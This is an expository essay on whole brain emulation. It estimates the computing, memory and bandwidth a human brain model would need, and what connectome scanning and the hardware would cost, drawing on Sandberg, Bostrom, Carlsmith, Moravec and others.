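Deep learning is evidence against the view that staying close to the brain helps. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not match a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that scaling them up seemed unlikely to close the gap. He argued that general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, so "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". But systems that learn by backpropagation and have no spiking neurons now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. These successes don't refute him on the physical skills he also mentioned, such as building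 a nest or loading a dishwasher.

Some ideas in deep learning came from the brain. Zador notes that the structure of the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, and that reinforcement learning drew on studies of animals. Engineers kept these ideas because they improved performance, and left out most other features of the brain.

Deep learning's developers could also see at each step that the next was worth paying for, because small networks worked a little and larger ones worked better. Brain-like learners so far lack such evidence, and comparisons between species are only a rough substitute. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares how much of the brain is telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. The share is 22% in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. The trend fits the idea that flexible intelligence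 comes from scaling up the part that learns. But these are a handful of species that differ in many other ways, and whales and dolphins, which have large brains, are a reason not to read too much into size.

The best remaining reason to imitate the brain is that it learns from so little data. Zador estimates that a child would have to ask a question roughly every second for the first year of life to get as many labels as an image-recognition system trained on 10 million examples. Language models now learn without labels by predicting the next word in ordinary text, but they train on far more text than any child hears. The human brain proves that a learner can reach human level on one childhood's experience. Nobody knows whether it does this through its learning rules, its inborn wiring or its drives, or whether spikes contribute at all.

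Builders who can't tell which of these features matter can either keep to biology and wait for neuroscientists to find the rules, or change the rules whenever the network does badly. Changing the rules may give them something that works sooner, but each change makes the project more like mainstream machine learning, and the brain's success gives them less reason to expect their own.

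## How much detail a copy needs, and the computing that follows

Builders who cannot tell which features of the brain matter can copy more of them to be safe, but each added detail takes more computing. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of a human brain would need from 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) if it were coarse to 10<sup>30</sup> if it tracked groups of proteins and their places in each cell. Following every molecule would take 10<sup>43</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could reach the lowest figure. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer from 2024, would need to be more than half a trillion times faster to reach 10<sup>30</sup>.

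### The levels of emulation

At the workshop behind the roadmap, John Fiala arranged brain models in levels from coarse to fine, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted these into a list of eleven. The units are modules like those of a classic AI program at the coarsest level, and whole brain regions at the next. Sandberg and Bostrom give no processing figures for these two levels or for the finest, quantum interactions. The other eight are as follows.

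| Level | What the model tracks | What it leaves out | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population network | Average activity of groups of neurons | Single neurons and spikes | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | The neuron's shape and ion channels | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, ion channels and ion concentrations in each compartment | Most of the cell's chemistry | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 |
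| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | Proteins and gene activity | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | How proteins combine | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of combined proteins | Where in the cell they are | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Distribution of complexes | Also their places in the cell | Individual molecules | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
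| Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | Quantum effects | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

A population network cannot use a learning rule that depends on which of two neurons fired first, because it has no individual spikes. Fiala thought a model needs at least the spiking level to capture what is specific to one person's brain. A spiking network of point neurons leaves out local events in dendrites. An electrophysiological model includes those events but lacks most of the chemistry behind lasting memory, which requires neurons to switch genes on and off.

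Sandberg and Bostrom calculated each processing figure by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{parts} \times \text{operations per part per step} \times \text{steps per second}$$

The estimate for the population network is based on 10<sup>13</sup> connections, with one operation each per step and 100 steps a second, which gives 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The estimate for the distribution of protein complexes is based on 10<sup>21</sup> quantities, with 1,000 operations each per step and a million steps a second, which gives 10<sup>30</sup>. The second figure is 10<sup>15</sup> times the first. The larger number of parts accounts for a factor of 10<sup>8</sup>, the extra work per part for 10<sup>3</sup> and the shorter time steps for 10<sup>4</sup>.

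The figures for the chemical levels are probably far too high. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a simulation at the metabolome level would update every concentration 10,000 times a second, the same rate as the voltages. But most metabolites change over seconds or longer, and gene activity changes over minutes or hours. Updating the 10<sup>18</sup> concentrations once a second would cut the figure from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>. A program can also mix levels, using simple rules with frequent updates for spikes and detailed rules with less frequent updates for chemistry.

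Some of the figures also contain arithmetic errors. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that the roadmap's inputs for a spiking network multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, not 10<sup>18</sup>. The roadmap's highest storage estimate, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat, has a larger error. It gives 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits for a brain of 10<sup>15</sup> compartments with 14 bytes each, but those inputs multiply to only 1.12 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits. The estimate is too high by a factor of 10<sup>11</sup>, the number of neurons, which was apparently multiplied in twice.

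Nobody expects to simulate a whole brain molecule by molecule. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of individual atoms usually cover less than a millionth of a second, whereas an ion channel may take milliseconds or longer to function. Modellers can use such simulations to learn how a channel behaves and then describe it with a simpler rule.

Most workshop participants settled on a level of detail between spiking networks and the metabolome. Two dissenters were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought parts of the first emulations might need to include protein complexes or even their positions, though most of a mature emulation could run at the spiking or electrophysiological level. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expect early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because at first nobody will know what can safely be left out. The first working copy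 could therefore need much more computing than the brain's abilities strictly require.

### How complicated a single neuron is

Whether point neurons are good enough depends mostly on what dendrites do. In a 2021 paper, which Carlsmith describes from its 2020 preprint, David Beniaguev and colleagues tested this by measuring how large an artificial network must be to imitate one cortical neuron. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, and trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and accounted for about 95% of the variation in voltage.

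The team then removed one type of channel, the NMDA receptor, from the detailed cell. These channels respond to a transmitter but pass much more current when the voltage around them is already high, so nearby inputs can reinforce each other. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the cell. Most of the extra complexity therefore came from one known mechanism.

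Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network takes about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would take 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

That is a weak reason to think a copy needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues say a smaller network might do the job. Their network also imitates a computer model of a neuron, so the result depends on how well that model matches a living cell. And a system may be hard to predict without performing equally sophisticated computation itself. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Brain modellers could also include NMDA receptors directly. A neuron made of five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments takes about 6 million FLOP/s, roughly 1/3,000 of what the seven-layer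 network needs, although nobody has shown that five compartments capture the receptors' effect.

Other studies that Carlsmith reviews found simpler models adequate. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) explained 94% of the variation in a detailed pyramidal-cell model with a two-layer network, and 82% with a single layer. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) gave another detailed model inputs resembling those in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree. In experiments on real cells, simplified models have predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons. But the experimenters injected current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, and recordings from living animals suggest that dendrites produce five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

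Dario Amodei, who advised the foundation that published Carlsmith's review and now runs Anthropic, suggested why even dendrites that process their inputs may add little to the computing needed. A dendritic tree combines inputs branch by branch, so it cannot have more places to combine them than it has inputs. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and then applies a threshold-like function that takes 10, for a total of 1,010 operations. If the inputs are first divided among ten branches, each with its own such function, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with one function for every input, the total would be only about eleven times that of the point neuron.

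This argument is weaker for a program that processes a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each of 1,000 inputs fires once a second, they deliver an average of one spike per millisecond, so the additions take almost no computing. Recalculating a hundred branches every millisecond would then take about 1,000 operations, so the dendrites would account for most of the work. Adding dendrites therefore increases the computing proportionally more for an efficient program than for one that already does a lot of unnecessary work.

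The exact settings of a neuron may matter less than its general design. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit in the crustacean stomach, and found that very different settings produced similar rhythms. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also makes it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models fail to reproduce. A model that leaves out too much detail may therefore pass an ordinary test but fail when conditions change.

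This evidence favours modelling each neuron with a few compartments as a cautious starting point. The fly model succeeded with point neurons, but that does not settle how much detail a human cortical neuron needs, because human cortical dendrites are much larger and receive different inputs.

### Glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions

Biologists long regarded glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as support for neurons, but some glia exchange chemical signals with neurons and can excite or inhibit them. Waves of calcium also spread through networks of glia. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modelling glia in fine detail would raise storage requirements at least tenfold. That may be too high, because a count that Carlsmith cites found about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, roughly as many as neurons. Glia should add less to processing, since their calcium levels change over seconds. Dividing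 each of these cells into 1,000 parts and updating every part ten times a second would take fewer than 10<sup>15</sup> updates a second.

Neuromodulators are more clearly necessary. They change mood, alertness and learning, and Sandberg and Bostrom think all of their interactions are probably crucial. Biologists knew of over 200 in 2008, and many drift beyond the synapse that released them. In simulations, a single release of dopamine is detectable up to 20 micrometres away and fades by half in about a tenth of a second.

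Even so, simulating neuromodulators need not take much computing. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> cubes 10 micrometres wide. Tracking 200 chemicals in every cube, 100 times a second, takes about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> updates a second. This is a few per cent of the computing needed to update every synapse each tenth of a millisecond. The hard part is finding out where each chemical comes from, which cells have receptors for it, and what it does to them.

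Gap junctions are channels that join two cells directly, so current flows between them without a transmitter. Electron microscopy often misses them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe LICONN, a form of expansion microscopy that has revealed gap junctions between glia in mouse brain. Gap junctions are awkward to simulate because current flows whenever the two cells' voltages differ, not only when a neuron fires, so a program has to update both cells together at every step.

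Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still poorly understand the functional importance of all three. A builder who includes them at a coarse level may need little computing for them, but much more experimental work.

### Ways to estimate the brain's computing

Someone who only wants human-level ability could avoid the question of detail by asking how much computing it would take to do the brain's useful work. Moravec estimated 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 10<sup>9</sup> operations a second to do what he took to be the retina's job, and he multiplied by 100,000 to cover the whole brain.

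Bostrom noted that this allows only about 1,000 operations a second per neuron. To stay within that limit, programmers would have to replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with short programs that do the same job. But nobody could write those programs before knowing what each group does. Bostrom concluded that this saving may come only after somebody has built the first copy of a whole brain.

It is also unclear whether the robot programs do everything a retina does. Carlsmith gives the retina method less weight for this reason, and because the rest of the brain may work differently. Some recent deep networks that imitate retinal cells need far more computing than Moravec estimated. Bostrom instead thought the method would overestimate the computing needed, since evolution has probably had more opportunity to streamline simple vision than abstract thought.

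Bostrom's own high estimate starts from synapses:

$$10^{11}\ \text{neurons} \times 5{,}000\ \text{synapses} \times 100\ \text{signals/s} \times 5\ \text{bits} = 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

Bostrom rounded this to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and treated it as close to an upper limit. His signal rate is much too high. Lennie (2003) calculated from the brain's energy use that cortical neurons average about 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often give higher rates, but they may favour the most active cells. At one spike a second, Bostrom's multiplication gives 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. But counting each bit as one operation leaves out everything that happens inside the neuron.

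Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The main one combines 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses with 0.1 to 1 spike a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. That gives between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount, from about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for a simple function every 10 milliseconds to about 10<sup>17</sup> for a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron. Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that they require more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%.

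Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much computing the brain can do. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Sandberg's calculation it can perform at most 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> irreversible operations a second. The roadmap's figures for simulating the brain at the level of the metabolome or finer are far above this. Most of the computing in such a simulation would go to molecular events that the brain cannot be using as separate steps of computation. Carlsmith does not regard the argument as airtight, but it suggests that a less detailed description of the brain exists that would take much less computing to simulate.

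These estimates are for a different question from the roadmap's. Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to match human abilities with the right software, which may be very hard to create. Someone who copies a brain to avoid understanding it may not find that software. So a figure of 10<sup>15</sup> is more relevant to a well-designed brain-like learner than to a first emulation, whose builders would have to simulate mechanisms they did not know how to simplify.

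### A worked example

Take a brain with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the low estimate, running in real time. If a program updates every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, it makes 10,000 rounds of updates a second:

$$10^{14} \times 10^4 = 10^{18}\ \text{updates per second}$$

If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and neurons fire 7 times a second, it needs far fewer:

$$10^{14} \times 7 = 7 \times 10^{14}\ \text{updates per second}$$

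The firing rate of 7 spikes per second is the lowest that Lu and colleagues used in a human-sized simulation in 2024, and it is high compared with the rate from Lennie's energy calculation. Updating only on spikes cuts the computing by a factor of about 1,400. The program still has to store every synapse, whether or not it is active. Storing each synapse's strength as a 32-bit number, or 4 bytes, takes 400 terabytes. If the program also has to list which neuron each synapse leads to, the memory roughly doubles.

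The neurons themselves need regular updates in either case. With 10<sup>14</sup> synapses shared among 86 billion neurons, each neuron has about 1,160 inputs. At 7 spikes a second per input, a spike arrives roughly every 0.12 milliseconds, so updating a neuron only when one arrives would save almost nothing. For point neurons, regular updates take little computing. At 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, all 86 billion need at most about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

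Zanichelli and colleagues also consider a more detailed brain. Each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and each synapse has a stock of transmitter that spikes use up and that recovers between them. A compartment takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, so the neurons alone need

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 5 \times 1{,}200 \times 1{,}000 \approx 5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The program still doesn't have to update a synapse between spikes, because the transmitter recovers along a known curve and the program can calculate the recovery when the next spike arrives. But each synapse needs more memory, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow one to three extra numbers for this short-term change. With three, plus the strength, a synapse takes 16 bytes. The table is based on the roadmap's allowance of ten operations per synapse update in a spiking network.

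| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, FLOP/s | Up to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Synapses updated every 0.1 ms, FLOP/s | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Synapses updated on spikes, FLOP/s | 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Total with updates on spikes, FLOP/s | About 10<sup>16</sup> | About 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Memory for the synapses' state | 400 terabytes | 1,600 terabytes |

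When synapses in the detailed brain are updated only on spikes, nearly all the arithmetic is in the neurons. The synapses still take up nearly all the memory, since the compartments' voltages and channel states need only about 7 terabytes. Updating on spikes reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about 20 in this version. Zanichelli and colleagues report savings of several powers of ten, as one would expect if each synapse update takes many more than ten operations.

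The computing required also depends heavily on the number of compartments. The roadmap's electrophysiological level has about 10,000 per neuron, roughly one for each synapse, which is the main reason its figure of 10<sup>22</sup> is so much higher than 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Zanichelli and colleagues say that highly detailed neurons could need hundreds of compartments. With 500 per neuron, this example would require 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

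El Capitan can perform 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s and has 5.4 petabytes (5,400 terabytes) of fast memory. The company xAI built its Colossus cluster from 100,000 Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs). In theory, Colossus exceeds 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and at 80 gigabytes per GPU it has about 8 petabytes of fast memory. Both machines date from 2024, and xAI was already planning to double Colossus, so the largest machines of 2026 are at least this big. In theory, either one could hold the detailed brain and do its arithmetic in real time if the simulation updates synapses only when spikes arrive. If it updates every synapse at every step, El Capitan is about six times too slow, while Colossus would use a tenth of its theoretical speed.

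That result depends on the low synapse count. With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the detailed brain model needs 16 petabytes, more than either machine has. Still, anyone who argues that no computer today is big enough for a human-sized brain model must be assuming much finer detail than five compartments.

### Why memory and links run short first

A processor reaches its theoretical speed only if data arrives as fast as it can use it. In 1998 Bostrom expected processor speed, not memory, to be the bottleneck, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Since then, arithmetic has sped up much more than the movement of data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips has grown 1.4-fold.

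Over twenty years, these rates compound to very different totals:

$$3^{10} \approx 59{,}000 \qquad 1.6^{10} \approx 110 \qquad 1.4^{10} \approx 29$$

Memory size has also fallen behind processing speed. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and performed 41 trillion operations a second, so it had about a quarter of a byte of memory for each operation per second. El Capitan is 42,400 times faster but has only 540 times the memory, or about 0.003 bytes for each operation per second.

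This slows brain models more than many other programs, because they do very little arithmetic with each number they fetch. Suppose Colossus ran the simple version of the brain and updated every synapse at every step. It would have to read 400 terabytes 10,000 times a second, or 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes a second. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so 100,000 of them read 3.35 × 10<sup>17</sup> bytes a second. The model would run at least 12 times slower than real time, with more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle.

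Updating on spikes cuts the data read from memory to about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes a second, under 1% of what the cluster can deliver. The real saving is smaller because the synapses a spike reaches may be scattered through memory, and memory chips deliver data in blocks, so the processor receives many numbers it doesn't need.

Spikes also have to travel between chips. In the worst case, every synapse is on a different chip from the neuron that feeds it, so the cluster has to deliver 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> messages a second, or 7 billion to each GPU. At 8 bytes a message, each GPU would receive 56 gigabytes a second, slightly more than the 50 gigabytes a second that a fast network link (400 gigabits a second) can carry.

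Most connections in the brain are local. In the scans behind Lu and colleagues' simulation, about 29% of connections in the cortex and 13% in the cerebellum extended beyond their own 3-millimetre cube of tissue. Programmers can therefore avoid most of the traffic between chips by keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain even along the fastest axons, so chips that hold distant regions can also collect spikes for a millisecond and send them together.

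Communication delay remains a problem even when the network has plenty of capacity. In a system of 100,000 chips, a chip that sent one bundle to every other chip each millisecond would send 100 million bundles a second, most of them nearly empty. A 2014 study that Zanichelli and colleagues cite identified the links between processors as a key bottleneck for spiking networks. A 2020 analysis found that memory speed and communication delays limited every kind of neuron simulation it covered, from point neurons to multi-compartment ones.

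Faster arithmetic alone would therefore not help much. Better software might, since engineers have spent a decade learning to spread AI training over thousands of chips, while most computational neuroscientists still use a single GPU or a small cluster. Neuromorphic hardware addresses the problem directly by placing memory beside its processors. It suits simple neuron models better than Hodgkin-Huxley ones, whose voltages and channels change continuously and must be calculated even when no spike arrives.

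### What the estimates leave out

The surroundings of a copied brain would take relatively little computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world for all the senses needs several hundred trillion FLOP/s, mostly for vision. Simulating all the sound waves in a room two metres across takes at most 16 trillion. The whole virtual world needs about a thousandth of the computing that the five-compartment brain does. But if Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain is right, the virtual world could need nearly as much computing as the brain.

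Leaving out long-term plasticity is more serious, because without it neither of the brains in the worked example could form new memories. A Hebbian rule takes perhaps three to five operations per synapse update, according to Carlsmith, and several experts thought that learning would only about double the total. Some researchers think each synapse needs several interacting variables to keep old memories while storing new ones. One model of that type is estimated to need roughly 2 to 30 times as much computing as a synapse with a single number. The extra variables would also take up memory, which is already the scarcer resource. If the learning rule depends on timing, the simulation also has to record when each neuron last fired, and write new strengths back as well as read the old ones.

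The least certain part of the computing estimate is fitting the model, which can take many runs, with its unknown parameters adjusted after each. Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure because the amount of computing depends so much on the model, the data and the method. In deep learning, training a network can take far more computing than using it once. An image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture, but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train.

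Training a brain-like learner means running it through a childhood. At 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, eighteen years of experience take about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, not counting any added for plasticity. If the first learning rule turns out to be wrong, the builders have to repeat some or all of that computation.

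## What scanning and hardware would cost, and who could pay

The largest computers of 2026 could hold a human-sized brain model, but their owners bought them for other work. Moravec (1998) expected this in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He thought the best supercomputers of his day were within a factor of a hundred of a brain's power, and that machines built a decade later would have more than enough. But he doubted that anyone would use them to build an artificial person. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human," he asked, when millions of real humans cost less? Scientists needed the supercomputers for calculations that cheaper computers couldn't do, so he expected AI researchers to have to wait until they could afford the same power themselves.

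### Why the budget sets the date

In an account Bostrom quotes, Moravec says AI researchers had already waited a long time for faster computers. In the mid-1960s, US defence money gave them access to $10 million supercomputers. They could get only $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. By the 1990s, many worked on personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Each dollar bought more computing every year, but budgets fell just as fast, so for decades their programs ran at about a million instructions per second, which Moravec compares to the power of an insect's brain. Once budgets stopped shrinking, speeds rose to 10 million instructions per second by 1993 and over 100 million by 1997.

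A short formula shows how much a budget matters:

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{P}{B}$$

Here *P* is today's price of a big enough machine, *B* is what the project can spend, *D* is the time the price takes to halve, and *t* is the wait. Suppose the machine costs $1 billion and the price halves every two years. A project with $1 billion can start now. A project with $10 million has to wait about 13 years, for the price to halve 6.6 times.

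In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether AI would advance faster if funders gave supercomputers to a few researchers and fired everyone else. Moravec answered with a model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with $100,000 workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million machines would have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model also needed to include how many trials the work requires and what each one costs. If extra workers were never less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. A brain-copying project faces the same choice between spending on hardware and spending on researchers,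 because a fast computer is useless to a team with neither a map of the brain nor a learning rule.

In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom stopped using the fastest machine as a yardstick and proposed asking how much computing $100 million buys. Manufacturers were increasingly building faster supercomputers by adding processors, so the record speed depended partly on how much the buyer could pay. In 1997, a machine that performed 3 trillion operations a second cost $94 million. El Capitan cost about $600 million. At its price per FLOP/s, $100 million now buys nearly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, about three times Bostrom's high estimate for the brain.

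Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built the budget into a forecast. In each of 100,000 random scenarios, the program picks a level of detail, a trend in computing prices and a budget for the computer. The budget is

$$B = 10^{\,6+3u}\ \text{dollars}$$

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. Budgets therefore run from $1 million to $1 billion, with a median of about $32 million, and a third of them fall in each tenfold band. The hardware is ready in the year when *B* buys enough computing to run the brain in real time. If prices halve every two years, the richest project gets there twenty years before the poorest.

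Sandberg suggests replacing this guessed range with real funding data, and notes that a slower emulation would need proportionally less money. The model's largest gap is the missing budget for scanning, which at present prices would cost far more than the computer.

### The price of a map

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, attributes more than 95% of the cost to proofreading, but the share is between 86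 and 95% in its own breakdown, which adds $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images.

Proofreading takes so much work because tracing programs have to be right almost every time. At a resolution of 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. A program that lost the axon once in 50,000 images would make about one mistake per millimetre, and some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. A mistake can split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one, and a person has to find and fix it.

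Wellcome's estimate, which comes to $100–300 and about three hours of work per neuron, may be low. According to Schons, proofreading can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron and costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, for the first worm connectome, to about $100 per neuron in recent projects on small animals. The table multiplies several per-neuron prices by the number of neurons.

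| Price per neuron | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (proofreading a rodent neuron today) | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 (small animals today) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

Mapping a human brain for $1 billion requires a price of about one cent per neuron, 10,000 times lower than today's best price of $100. The price took almost forty years to fall 165-fold, from $16,500 to $100. At that pace, a further 10,000-fold fall would take nearly seventy years.

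Price per neuron is a crude measure because neurons differ so much in size. About 69 billion of the human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, so most cerebellar neurons should be cheaper to trace than a large cortical cell. The cost of imaging depends on volume instead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

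If each microscope lasted five years, the project would need 38,000 of them. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to buy and about as much again to maintain, so the total would be between $38 billion and $760 billion. At the hourly rates of $1,000 to $5,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues report, the total would be at least $1.7 trillion. Imaging alone would make a human map unaffordable with today's electron microscopes.

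### Ways to make the map cheaper

Automation could reduce the cost of proofreading, the largest item in the mouse budget. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It scores whether two fragments, if joined, would look like a real neuron, and rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce Wellcome's proofreading estimate from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

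Mapping a whole human brain needs software that works with almost no human checking. Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron on a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, the whole brain would take 150 million person-years, and PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving would still leave nearly 2 million.

Expansion microscopy makes imaging cheaper. It swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under a light microscope, and laboratories can use instruments that cost a few hundred thousand dollars. These instruments are currently slow. The LICONN team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, and at that rate one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Other light microscopes collect data 56 times faster, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing neurons.

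The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates, roughly and with the help of an AI model, that a scan combining the two would take 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would require 16,000 microscopes at up to $250,000 each, or about $4 billion of equipment, compared with about $100 billion for electron microscopy. Between 1,000 and 2,000 people would prepare the tissue, cutting it into 1.2 million blocks. Nobody has yet shown that the combination works, and each extra round of staining for more proteins would add to the cost.

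Protein barcodes make the tracing itself easier. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron produces its own random combination. Coloured antibodies then reveal the combination, so a program can recognise two fragments as the same cell even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing. With 25 markers that are each present or absent, there are 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possible codes. That is far fewer than the number of human neurons, but confusion is likely only between cells that touch. If a neuron connects to 5,000 others, the chance that one of them has the same code is

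$$\frac{5{,}000}{2^{25}} \approx 0.015\%$$

About 13 million neurons in a human brain would have such a double, and their positions would help to tell many of them apart.

Delivering the genes is the harder problem. Zanichelli and colleagues say that one of the better viruses reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. Better software and faster microscopes look more practical for human brains.

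Even if scanning were cheap, storing the images would be expensive. Images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $480 billion a year. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which could cut the cost to about $4 billion a year.

With these advances combined, Schons thinks a team could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the same essay, he says the first mouse map could cost in the low hundreds of millions, then multiplies by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. These estimates depend on software doing nearly all the proofreading.

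No one has tested them on a whole mammalian brain. So far, only very small animals, such as worms and flies, have complete connectomes. The largest detailed mouse map covers a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, and Schons says people are still proofreading it. In October, The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) described a project led by Davi Bock. His laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome and now wants to bring fast imaging to the rest of biology.

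### The price of the computer

The computer would cost much less than the map of the brain. The 2026 essay estimates that one real-time emulation with five-compartment neurons needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs, with a central estimate of 20,000, mainly to hold the synapses in memory. Renting 20,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The table compares them with other machines, assuming that each H100 costs about $30,000 and draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

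| Machine | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | About $600 million | About 30 megawatts |
| 20,000 H100s, for one emulation | About $600 million for the chips | About 30 megawatts |
| Colossus, first 100,000 H100s | About $3 billion for the chips | About 150 megawatts |
| One of the largest new AI sites of 2026 | Tens of billions of dollars | About 1,000 megawatts |

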